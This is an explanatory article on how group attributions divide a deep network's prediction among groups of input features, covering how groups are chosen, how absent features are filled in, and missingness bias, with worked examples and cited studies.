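# Explaining how deep networks weigh groups of input features, and what such explanations cannot show

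## What a group attribution is and why features are grouped

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a row of a spreadsheet, into a prediction by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. An attribution is a set of scores that divides such a prediction among the parts of the input. A group attribution assigns the scores to groups of input features, such as regions of an image, phrases, sensors or families of related variables. The scores can divide a single prediction or the model's average performance over many predictions.

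In an invented image example, a classifier scores a photograph 0.9 for "heron", and a group attribution credits 0.5 to the bird, 0.3 to the reeds and 0.1 to the water. The credit given to the background is a reason for the classifier's owner to test it on a heron in a different setting, such as a car park. In a film review (also invented), the phrase "not good" can get one negative score, whereas word-by-word scores might count "good" as praise. For tabular data, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, describe a house-price model whose inputs fall into five groups: the building's own attributes, luxury amenities, locality, surroundings and sales history. A buyer could learn from the group scores that locality raised the predicted price of a central flat.

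### Why a network anyone can read is still opaque

Each unit in the network, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on labelled examples. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) points out that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone can inspect all the weights, even billions of them, and a computer can run the calculation. But the network's logic is "largely semantically unintelligible". In a simple linear regression, each coefficient multiplies a named variable, so a reader can see how that variable affects the prediction. A weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of another neuron, which depends on a great many others, and nobody can generally translate that weight into a statement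 about the subject of the prediction.

Much of a deep network's opacity comes from its size. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a 2026 paper on opacity in science, traces this idea to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations and called a computation opaque when it has more relevant steps than a human can follow. Access to the training code does not help much. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training procedure as transparent, since students in a first course often write their own, and locates the opacity in the trained model. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the weights got their values. The two positions are compatible, because a person can know a rule without understanding what a billion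 applications of it will produce. Attribution deals with the trained model. From here on, an opaque model means a predictive model whose computation a person cannot follow from input to output.

Attribution treats a network as a function and measures how its output depends on parts of the input, without trying to interpret the weights. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods all simulate the removal of some features and see how the prediction changes. They compare this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator removes one circumstance and checks whether the effect disappears. Such an experiment shows how the model behaves, but it is harder to determine how much we can conclude from it about the model's reasoning.

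### The basic definitions

A feature is one of the model's input values, written x₁, x₂, …, x_d. People choose how large a feature is. An image feature can be a pixel or a patch of pixels, and a text feature is usually a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses patches for images and tokens for text. A group is a set of features that receives a single score. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, the groups form a partition. Groups can also overlap, but then adding up the members' scores no longer gives the right total, so *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) has to rescale the group scores.

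A post hoc explanation is computed for an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to design the network from the start so that its output is a sum over groups. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across a dataset. Some papers use these two words differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses "local" for the effect of tiny changes and "global" for the effect measured against a baseline, both for a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows this usage.

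Dividing credit for a prediction requires a reference input, often called a baseline, to compare the prediction against. The reference can be a single input, such as a blank image or an average row, or a set of inputs, such as a sample of the training data. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features or groups in the set S count as present. In its simplest form, the features in S keep their actual values and all others take their values from the reference input. Then v(S) equals the actual prediction, f(x), when S contains every feature, and the output at the reference, f(x′), when S is empty.

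Completeness is the property that the scores φ add up to the difference between those two outputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_g = f(x) − f(x′)

The heron scores add up to 0.9, so they are complete if the classifier's output at the reference input is 0. But completeness does not determine how to split the total. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, neither input changes the output alone, so each gets 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second input changes, so it gets the whole 1. Both answers are complete and correct, so a score is only meaningful relative to its reference.

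### Four things "how much does this group matter?" can mean

Someone who asks this may want to know the group's contribution, which is how far its actual value moved this prediction from the output at the reference input. Shapley values, Owen values and integrated gradients measure this. Or they may want to know the model's average reliance on the group, which is how much worse its predictions over a dataset would be without the group. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the group's values among the examples and recording the rise in error.

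Local sensitivity is how much the output would change if the group changed and all other features stayed fixed. For very small changes, the gradient measures this, since it is the rate at which the output changes with each input. For larger changes, a tester substitutes different values for the group and runs the model again. Sufficiency is whether the group alone would produce the same prediction. A keep-only test checks this by keeping the group and removing the other features.

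A feature's contribution can differ from the model's sensitivity to it, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar is worth almost ten times as much in the second investment. But suppose (the sums are invented) that the investor has put $50,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Against a reference of zero, the first contributes $52,500 and the second $10,000. The investor would use the sensitivities to decide where to put another dollar and the contributions to see where the predicted capital comes from. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat stretch the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire change in output.

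In current language models, ranking factors by the effect of changing each one also gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of keeping each one alone. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, four of them GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings. In one task, the model chose among 13 financial advisors for each of 100 synthetic clients, whose profiles had 18 fields. The researchers replaced one field with the most different valid value and counted how often the recommendation changed. Then they kept that field, masked the other 17 and counted how often the original recommendation stayed the same. For the three fields that a model named as most influential, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the correlations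 ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

These numbers deserve some caution because a ranking of three items is coarse, each test had three trials, and a client profile with 17 masked fields is an unusual input for a model. The researchers avoided masking in their main change test for the advisor task because missing information might itself affect the answer. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the interventions, but the questions can have different answers even without noise.

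### Two duplicate features

Here is an invented model with two inputs, a pair of sensors on the same door. Each reads 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, and they always agree. The model outputs 1 if either sensor reads 1. Take an open door as the input and a closed door as the reference:

- v(neither sensor) = 0
- v(first sensor only) = 1
- v(second sensor only) = 1
- v(both sensors) = 1

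Removing either sensor alone leaves the output at 1, because the other sensor is enough to keep it there, but removing both drops it to 0. Testing one feature at a time therefore gives each sensor a score of 0, as if neither mattered, and the scores don't add up to the 1 that needs explaining. The Shapley value averages each sensor's contribution over the orders in which the sensors could be added. The first sensor added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each gets 1/2.

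Suppose the door is open in 30% of the records and the model's job is to report an open door. The four questions then have these answers:

| Question | One sensor | Both as one group |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution against the reference (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average reliance (rise in error rate with the reading fixed at 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Local sensitivity (drop in output when the reading flips to 0) | 0 | 1 |
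| Sufficiency (output with nothing else present) | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the measure, one sensor gets half the credit, none of it, or all of it, and each figure is correct for the question that measure answers. The figure in the second row also depends on the procedure. A permutation test that shuffles one sensor's readings would give 0.21 instead of 0, because false "open" readings would appear in 21% of the records. When both sensors are in one group, the three measures that concern this single prediction agree.

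### Why group features at all

Single pixels and tokens rarely mean anything on their own. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that removing one pixel is unlikely to make a meaningful difference to a prediction, which is why grouping is common for images. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph and mapped the drop in the network's output. Only the bigger squares produced a map that centred on the main subject. This is good evidence that the size of the unit changes the attribution, but weaker evidence that bigger units make it more accurate, since a map that looks sensible to people may still misdescribe the model.

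Related features also share credit, so each can look unimportant. Jullum and colleagues note that when features are highly dependent, their joint contribution is scattered over many small Shapley values. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) gives synonyms and sensors whose readings move together as typical cases, and proposes scoring the whole set directly. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) gave a model an exact copy of a useful feature, and the original and the copy each received half the importance.

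They then found it in medical data, using a model that adds up separate functions of its features, which makes it much easier to interpret than a deep network. The task was to identify a depressive symptom in adolescents from 154 measurements. The strongest single feature was emotional stability, a personality trait. The strongest group was life events and childhood trauma, most of whose features correlate highly with one another and score low individually. Two other ways of ranking the groups also put life events and personality in the top two places, so the result does not depend on one formula. In a second dataset, of 105,336 hip-replacement patients, a group of neighbourhood variables was about eight times as important as race in predicting death within 90 days, though the comparison is uneven because it sets several variables against one.

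The remaining reason to group features is to reduce computation. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible subsets, so an exact Shapley value for one of M features has 2^(M−1) terms. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, sorting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in each Shapley value from about 563 trillion to 16. The usual alternative is to sample some of the subsets, but they think this only slightly increases the number of features that can feasibly be handled.

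Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can hide the contribution of a single feature that someone cares about. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that the Owen value divides credit first among the groups and then among the members of each, which recovers some of that detail. A more serious problem arises when features in a group have opposing effects. Bosschieter and colleagues built a dataset with two highly correlated features that pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and the pair scored lower than either feature alone because the two effects nearly cancelled. The same could happen in a real hospital if age raises the risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication.

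There is also no standard way to group features. Jullum and colleagues suggest trying several groupings of the same prediction. The choice of groups can affect the result. If the two door sensors are in different groups, removing one group at a time will again suggest that neither sensor matters.

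## Choosing the groups

Analysts often group the columns of a table by meaning or by how closely they vary together. For images, text and recordings, the groups usually follow the layout of the input. Some methods derive the groups from the model's behaviour.

### Meaning and dependence

Jullum and colleagues illustrate grouping by meaning with a model that predicts whether a customer will buy an item. They sort its inputs into customer details, purchasing history, date and time, and pricing. A shop could learn that the date and time made a purchase on a Friday night less likely. They also grouped 23 features from 10,302 car insurance records into personal information, track record and facts about the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim and his track record raised it. Groups like these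 are easy to explain to a customer, and someone who knows the subject can draw them up without looking at the model.

The alternative is to group features that carry overlapping information. An analyst computes the correlation between every pair of features and runs a clustering algorithm, which puts strongly correlated features together. Suppose the shop always holds its sales just before public holidays (an invented detail). Grouping by meaning would put "current sale" with pricing and "upcoming holiday" with date and time. Clustering would join the two features because they rise and fall together, and so keep their shared effect in one score. However, a cluster may have no obvious name, and its membership can change with the data. Clustering can also miss features that act jointly in the model, because correlation describes only the data. For instance, the model might multiply two uncorrelated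 features.

Some groupings are uncontroversial. Many models receive a category such as occupation as a row of 0s and 1s, with one column for each possible value. Those columns belong together because they record a single fact about the customer.

### Text, time and mixed inputs

In a sentence, words form phrases and phrases form clauses. A parser, a program that works out the grammar, can supply these as nested groups and keep "not" together with "good". But a network may combine words in ways that don't follow the grammar. Agglomerative Contextual Decomposition instead builds its hierarchy of phrases from the network itself. But Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that this method depends on the network's particular architecture.

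For time series, Jullum and colleagues suggest scoring chunks of the recording, since a score for a single moment may not interest anyone. Equal windows are the simplest choice, but a boundary can cut an event such as a heartbeat in half and split its credit between two windows. Windows that follow the events avoid this if someone can find the events first. Recordings from several sensors can be grouped by sensor to show which one mattered, or by window to show when.

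For a model that takes an image and a question, the obvious coarse partition is image and text. Scoring these two groups can reveal that the model barely uses the image. For example, a model asked for the colour of a banana could answer "yellow" without using the image, which would then score close to 0. When the image does matter, the analyst needs a finer partition to find which parts matter. The text score is harder to interpret, because removing the whole question leaves the model with no question to answer.

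### Why the partition is part of the result

Take an invented model whose output is x₁ − x₂. Both inputs are 1 and the reference input is 0 for both:

- v(neither) = 0
- v(x₁ only) = 1
- v(x₂ only) = −1
- v(both) = 0

As a single group, the pair scores v(both) − v(neither) = 0, the same as a pair that the model ignored. When the features are scored separately, x₁ gets +1, because adding it raises the output by 1 whether it comes first (from 0 to 1) or second (from −1 to 0). By the same reasoning, x₂ gets −1. The scores add up to 0 under both partitions, so a completeness check would not detect that the two effects cancel in the single-group score. Adding up the absolute values of the members' scores does detect it, since the total here is 2 rather than 0.

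The two door sensors from the previous section are the opposite case, because merging them revealed what removing each alone had hidden. So neither small nor large groups are safer in general.

It may seem that an analyst could avoid the choice by scoring every feature separately and adding up the scores later. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, show that this can produce inconsistent explanations. One of their examples is a model of the risk that a borrower will default:

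risk = σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The feature x₁ counts payments less than three months late, x₂ counts payments more than three months late, and x₃ is income. The reference is 0 for all three. If a client with values (3, 3, 2) lets the three newer late payments run past three months, the values become (0, 6, 2). The client's record is now worse, but the summed Shapley values for late payments fall from 1.25 to 1.00, and the sum from integrated gradients falls from 1.80 to 1.50.

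The drop comes from combinations in which only some of the late payments count as present. With only the three newer debts present, the first client's risk is close to 1, and adding income brings it close to 0. Income therefore scores about −0.25, and the late payments must total 1.25 for the scores to add up to the risk of about 1. After the change, the six old debts outweigh income whenever they are present, so income scores about 0. If the late payments form one group, the calculation never includes only some of them, and the group scores 1.00 both times. That score doesn't rise for the worse record either, but the predicted risk was already almost 1.

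Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a public credit dataset. When one client's 30-day late payment became a 60-day one, the summed scores for late payments fell with both methods, but not with the Owen value, which takes the groups into account. We can't infer from one client how common such reversals are. In another example, the lender records the same debts as "total" and "over three months" instead of "under three months" and "over three months". The prediction stays the same, but the summed Shapley values for late payments rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same units, and grouping a ratio with the quantity used to calculate it.

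Recoding a single feature can also change its score. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), sorting age into bins moved it from first to fifth in importance for one person, even though the classifier stayed the same. The scores came from SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. But in a controlled test on income data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), binning age barely changed the rankings. The size of the effect evidently varies, and one person's scores are weak evidence of how large it usually is.

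### Image regions

For images, a segmentation algorithm usually supplies the groups. A grid divides the image into rectangles. SLIC, a standard algorithm, clusters nearby pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels, each treated as one feature.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters for scanned documents. They trained a network to sort scans into 16 categories and explained its predictions with LIME. This method hides random sets of regions, runs the network on each altered image, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per region. Many of the scans carry an identification code that reveals the category. Such a code is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with it.

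With regions drawn around blocks of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merged the small code with the background. The network was the same each time, so an auditor who used SLIC would have missed the shortcut in most of these documents solely because of how the regions were drawn.

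The text regions also did better in a test that started with a blank page and restored regions in order of importance. The network's confidence rose faster, averaging 0.764 over the process against 0.374 for SLIC. Repeated runs of LIME also agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.933 against 0.792. But a plain 4×4 grid, which ignores the page's content, had the highest correlation, 0.975, so much of the stability seems to come from having few regions to score. In 3D medical scans, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that regions that ignored the organs gave noisier maps, although their coarser resolution may have contributed.

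A hierarchy can use regions of several sizes. The top level might separate a car from its background, the next level might separate the wheels from the body, and the bottom level might consist of single pixels. The Owen value can then divide each region's credit among its parts. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if the levels are consistent with one another. They require what they call the positive T-property, under which a model that assigns a region to a category must also assign every larger region containing it to that category. For example, a model that classifies a dog's face alone as "dog" must also classify any larger region that includes the face as "dog".

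A grid can break this rule because its lines ignore the objects. One rectangle may contain the dog's face, and the next rectangle up may add so much background clutter that the model no longer outputs "dog". SLIC works from colour and position, so it can also split an object or join part of it to something unrelated. Zhou and colleagues' method, O-Shap, builds its regions in a different way:

1. An edge detector finds places where brightness changes sharply, and the areas enclosed by edges become the first regions.
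2. The method shows the model each region alone, with the rest of the image masked by a mean value, and records the model's score.
3. It merges neighbouring regions whose scores are close, and repeats this until the whole image is one region. This typically takes four or five levels.
4. It computes Owen values over the resulting hierarchy.

Zhou and colleagues' proof that these regions satisfy the T-property assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores. Deep networks need not behave this way, so the merging rule makes consistency more likely but does not guarantee it. In a hypothetical example, each wheel of a bicycle might score highly for "unicycle" on its own. The method would merge the wheels because their scores match, but together they could score highly for "bicycle" and poorly for "unicycle".

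They tried O-Shap on five image datasets (brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA faces and PASCAL VOC 2012) and one table of census data. The main numerical comparison used ImageNet-S50, which has 50 categories and hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The rivals were SHAP, h-SHAP (which uses a fixed hierarchy of rectangles), Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients, and two methods that hide parts of the image, Occlusion and RISE. These are the results for the three strongest methods on a ResNet50 network:

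| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline (mIoU) | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Concentration of the scores on the object (EBPG) | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with a box around the object (Bbox) | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap has a clear lead in overlap and a negligible one in concentration, but it clearly loses to SHAP on the box measure. It was also about five times slower than h-SHAP. The first three measures give a map a higher score for landing on the object, which is right only if the network used the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would score badly. Zhou and colleagues compare their regions with grid and SLIC versions only through example heatmaps, so they haven't measured how much of the gain comes from the T-property.

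*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy of image regions without running the model. Starting from single pixels, it repeatedly merges the neighbouring regions that give the lowest value of a formula combining colour range, area and perimeter. It then uses a fixed number of model runs to split the regions with the highest scores. The number of runs needed grows roughly fourfold with each level of a balanced hierarchy, so regions that follow an object's edges need many fewer runs than a grid that takes several more cuts to isolate the object.

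In seven experiments, ShapBPT outperformed the grid version of SHAP and the other methods tested. One experiment replaced the network with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. The object's outline is the correct answer in that case, so the main objection to overlap scores does not apply. In a separate study, 20 people ranked maps from four methods by how helpful they were, and they put ShapBPT first 51% of the time and the grid version first 6% of the time. Rashid and colleagues did not test ShapBPT against O-Shap, so it is unclear whether using the model while building the regions is worth the extra runs.

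### Groups taken from the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, let the model determine the groups for any kind of input. They look for sets of features that the model combines in ways that addition can't separate. Two sets A and B interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

|v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B)| > ε

Here v is the change from the output at the reference input, and ε is a small threshold. Testing every possible pair of sets would take far too long, so the algorithm searches by halves:

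1. Take the first feature and test it against all the others as one block.
2. If they don't interact, the feature is a group on its own. If they do, split the block in half and test each half, continuing until the search reaches the individual features responsible.
3. Add those features to the group and test the enlarged group against the rest. When it picks up nothing more, start again with the next unused feature.

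The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features (n log n for n features). Each group's score is then v of that group, because groups that don't interact contribute the same amount whatever order they are added in.

Sivill and Flach give the example x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. The first test compares x₁ with the other two and gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so x₁ stands alone. The second compares x₂ with x₃ and gives 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so they form a group. The scores are 1 for x₁ and 2 for the pair, whereas ordinary Shapley values give each feature 1. The test also handles both difficult cases above. It separates x₁ from x₂ in the cancellation example, since 0 − 1 − (−1) = 0, and joins the two door sensors, since 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

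On three artificial functions, the method found every group correctly. Its attribution error was 0, against 0.34 to 1.14 for Shapley values, but this comparison favours it by design because the correct answer for each feature was the value of its whole group. On three real datasets, Sivill and Flach report that removing the top-scoring group brought the prediction closer to its reference level than removing the top feature from rival methods. This is easier for a group because removing it can take out more features. However, in their table for the diabetes data, one rival has a smaller remaining distance (0.010) than their method (0.050).

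The method is harder to apply to a deep network. Sivill and Flach ran their real-data tests on models made of decision trees, and they acknowledge that the method puts all the features of a model such as x₁x₂x₃ into one group. Most features in a deep network probably interact at least slightly, so the groups would depend heavily on ε. Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied a lot with ε when v accounted for correlations in the data.

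### A procedure

Since no grouping suits every model, an analyst can at least make the choice visible:

1. **Fix the groups before seeing any scores.** Write down the groups and the reason for each. If an algorithm forms them, fix its settings in advance, such as O-Shap's edge thresholds or the value of ε. Otherwise it is possible to keep regrouping until an awkward result disappears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* describes a similar trick, in which a vendor recodes the features to hide the importance of a protected one, with little effect on predictions and no retraining.
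2. **Compute at least two partitions.** Choose ones that could disagree, such as one by meaning and one by correlation, or a coarse partition and a finer one. Near-duplicates should share a group in at least one of them, and features with opposing effects should be apart in at least one.
3. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same reference input and scoring method for both. If the method samples at random, run it several times. In the controlled test of binning, rerunning LIME changed the rankings more than binning did, so a single run could have made noise look like an effect of the new representation.
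4. **Report both sets of scores.** Suppose that pricing scores close to 0 in the shop's model, but a finer partition gives the high price −0.3 and the discount +0.3 (again invented numbers). A shop that saw only the first result might conclude that it could drop the discount without losing the sale.

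## Deciding what it means for a group to be absent

A network needs a value for every input, so an analyst can't remove a group without putting other values in its place. The group's score depends partly on those values.

### Three value functions

Suppose the analyst keeps the features in S and removes the rest, R. Let x be the actual input, x′ a single reference input, X a random example from the data, and E an average over such examples. The three standard value functions are:

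| Name | Formula | What replaces the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) | The values in one chosen input |
| Interventional | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Values from random examples, whatever the kept features are |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Values from examples that match the kept features |

In an invented example, a model prices a four-bedroom house from its number of bedrooms and floor area, and the analyst removes the floor area. The fixed-reference version replaces it with one value, perhaps 90 square metres. The interventional version runs the model with the floor area of every house in the data, including studios, and averages the prices. The conditional version does the same with only the floor areas of four-bedroom houses.

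The choice also changes the total that the scores must add up to. With every feature absent, the interventional and conditional versions give the model's average prediction instead of f(x′). Sarpong and Commey note that these two versions agree only when the features are independent.

They can be far apart when one feature is a copy of another. For example, a model might output x₁ and ignore x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the input to explain.

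| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only x₂ is present, the interventional version fills in x₁ with random values whose mean is 0, so the average output is 0. The conditional version uses only examples in which x₂ is 1. Since x₁ is also 1 in all of them, the output is 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding the features, which gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 in the interventional case, and each a score of 1/2 in the conditional case.

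If the two features form one group, only the first and last rows of the table matter, and the group scores 1 either way. This works because the copy is inside the group. If x₂ were in a different group, the two groups' scores would differ just as the two features' scores did. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) finds that interventional group scores approximate conditional ones when the groups depend only weakly on each other, which is a good reason to group by dependence. But grouping doesn't help someone who needs separate scores for two related features.

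### Describing the model or describing the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that x₂ deserves no credit. The model ignores x₂, so changing it can never change the output, and a nonzero score would mislead anyone who wants to know what the model does. They reason that the inputs cause the output inside the computer, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise be. By contrast, observing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is also 1, so the conditional average mixes the effect of x₁ into the score for x₂.

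SHAP's original theory used the conditional version, but its software substituted the interventional one because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the substitute was right, and that researchers who tried to improve it with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. An auditor who saw only the interventional scores could have concluded that the second network was no longer biased, even though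 its predictions had hardly changed.

The trick works because the network can instead use other columns that contain information about sex. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is correct, since the second network doesn't use the sex column. That seems right to me as a description of the computation, but it isn't what the auditor wanted to know.

A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove discrimination, because correlation alone can produce one. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs.

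Frye and colleagues' other main objection is that interventional scores depend on impossible inputs. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, plus a few outliers in which the first five features take the opposite value. A detector learned to spot the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. The interventional scores didn't for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often. The interventional calculation had mixed values from different examples, which broke the agreement between features and created new outliers.

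Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the use, and they tested one case of each kind. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This is close to guaranteed for their model, a logistic regression, because the interventional score measures almost exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. But that effect is also what a rejected applicant needs to know, since changing a feature that the model ignores won't help them get a loan.

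Their second case used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the other ranking did. A sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated set and leave out the others, so it can miss the gene that matters. Conditional scores spread the credit across the set, which is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments.

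So an analyst should use interventional scores to find out which inputs the model responds to, and conditional scores to find out which information predicts its output. Computing both makes sense for an audit like the one on census income. If sex had a zero interventional score and a large conditional score, the auditor would have reason to look for other columns that stand in for it. However, neither kind of score is safe against deliberate deception. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) argues that even exact conditional scores can be manipulated through the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

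Conditional scores are also harder to compute. The analyst rarely knows how the absent features vary once the others are fixed, and must estimate this for every combination of kept features. Researchers are still developing ways to do so. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables to make the estimates, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a statistical estimator for continuous features. A poor estimate can produce a wrong score even when a conditional score is the right choice.

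*RelShap* (2026) offers a compromise for cases where one feature is known to determine another, as a date of birth determines an age. It fills in the second feature whenever the first is present, and otherwise draws replacements independently. In its worked example of a linear model with two inputs, half of the second feature's interventional score moves to the first. The analyst needs to know the rule that links the two features, but not the whole distribution of the data.

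### What analysts actually put in the gap

For images, the simplest replacement is a solid colour. Black is popular because a value near zero seems neutral, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that the choice is arbitrary when only part of the image is masked or the network adds constants to its sums. Painting a black cat black also changes very little, so the cat may appear unimportant. Grey has the same problem with grey objects. Both colours add sharp edges that were not in the photograph.

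Blurring avoids the hard edges but leaves colours and rough shapes behind. A blurred orange may still be recognisable from its colour, in which case its region would score too low. Generated infill approximates the conditional version by using a second model to fill the region with something plausible given the surroundings. The result looks more natural, but the second model may replace the missing object with a similar one. If it fills the gap left by a boat in a harbour scene with another boat, the prediction "boat" won't change, and the original boat will seem unimportant.

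Words are easy to delete from text, but deleting them can change the grammar and shifts every later word to a new position. Deleting "dull" from "The film was not dull" leaves a fragment, so the score partly reflects how the model responds to a fragment. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions intact. This is reasonable for a model trained with such tokens, but another model may process the token as an unfamiliar word with its own meaning.

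In tables, analysts often replace an absent feature with its column's mean. This gives no credit to a feature whose value happens to be average, even if the model relies on it heavily. Means can also describe something impossible, such as a customer who is 0.3 of a homeowner. Values from sampled rows are real, and taking all the replacements from the same row keeps them consistent with one another, but they can still clash with the values the analyst kept. Frye and colleagues found this with data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. The data included four weights and three lengths that vary closely together. In a network that predicted whether an abalone was older than the median, one measurement got a large negative interventional score for its contribution to accuracy, as though the network would do better without it. The conditional scores were very different.

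### Missingness bias

All of these replacements can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The replacement itself may then affect the model's output, a distortion called missingness bias. Jain and colleagues demonstrated it in ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time. When they blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, the network's answer changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether or not the squares covered important parts of the image. Across many images, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject by the time a quarter of the image was black.

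Jain and colleagues also ran LIME on the network with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did. In a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked regions and checks whether the prediction changes, the network's explanations did no better than random ones.

One proposal is to use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can process any subset of them, so an analyst can drop patches without painting over them. The transformer kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. Its LIME explanations also stopped depending on the replacement colour, because dropped patches don't need one. For ResNet-50, retraining on images with half of the patches blacked out reduced the bias, but the explanations then describe the retrained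 network rather than the original.

Missingness bias is a particular concern for groups because it tends to grow as more of the input is removed. A region that covers half of an image could score higher than a small one partly because removing it makes the image more unusual.

### Correcting the bias after training

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's output and leave its weights alone. One of their examples is a brain-scan classifier that correctly reports a tumour, then switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, learns to undo such shifts:

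1. Take a set of ordinary inputs, mask random features in each, and run the model on both versions.
2. Collect the model's raw class scores for the masked version, z, and its predicted class for the original.
3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected scores, Wz + b, predict the original class as well as possible.
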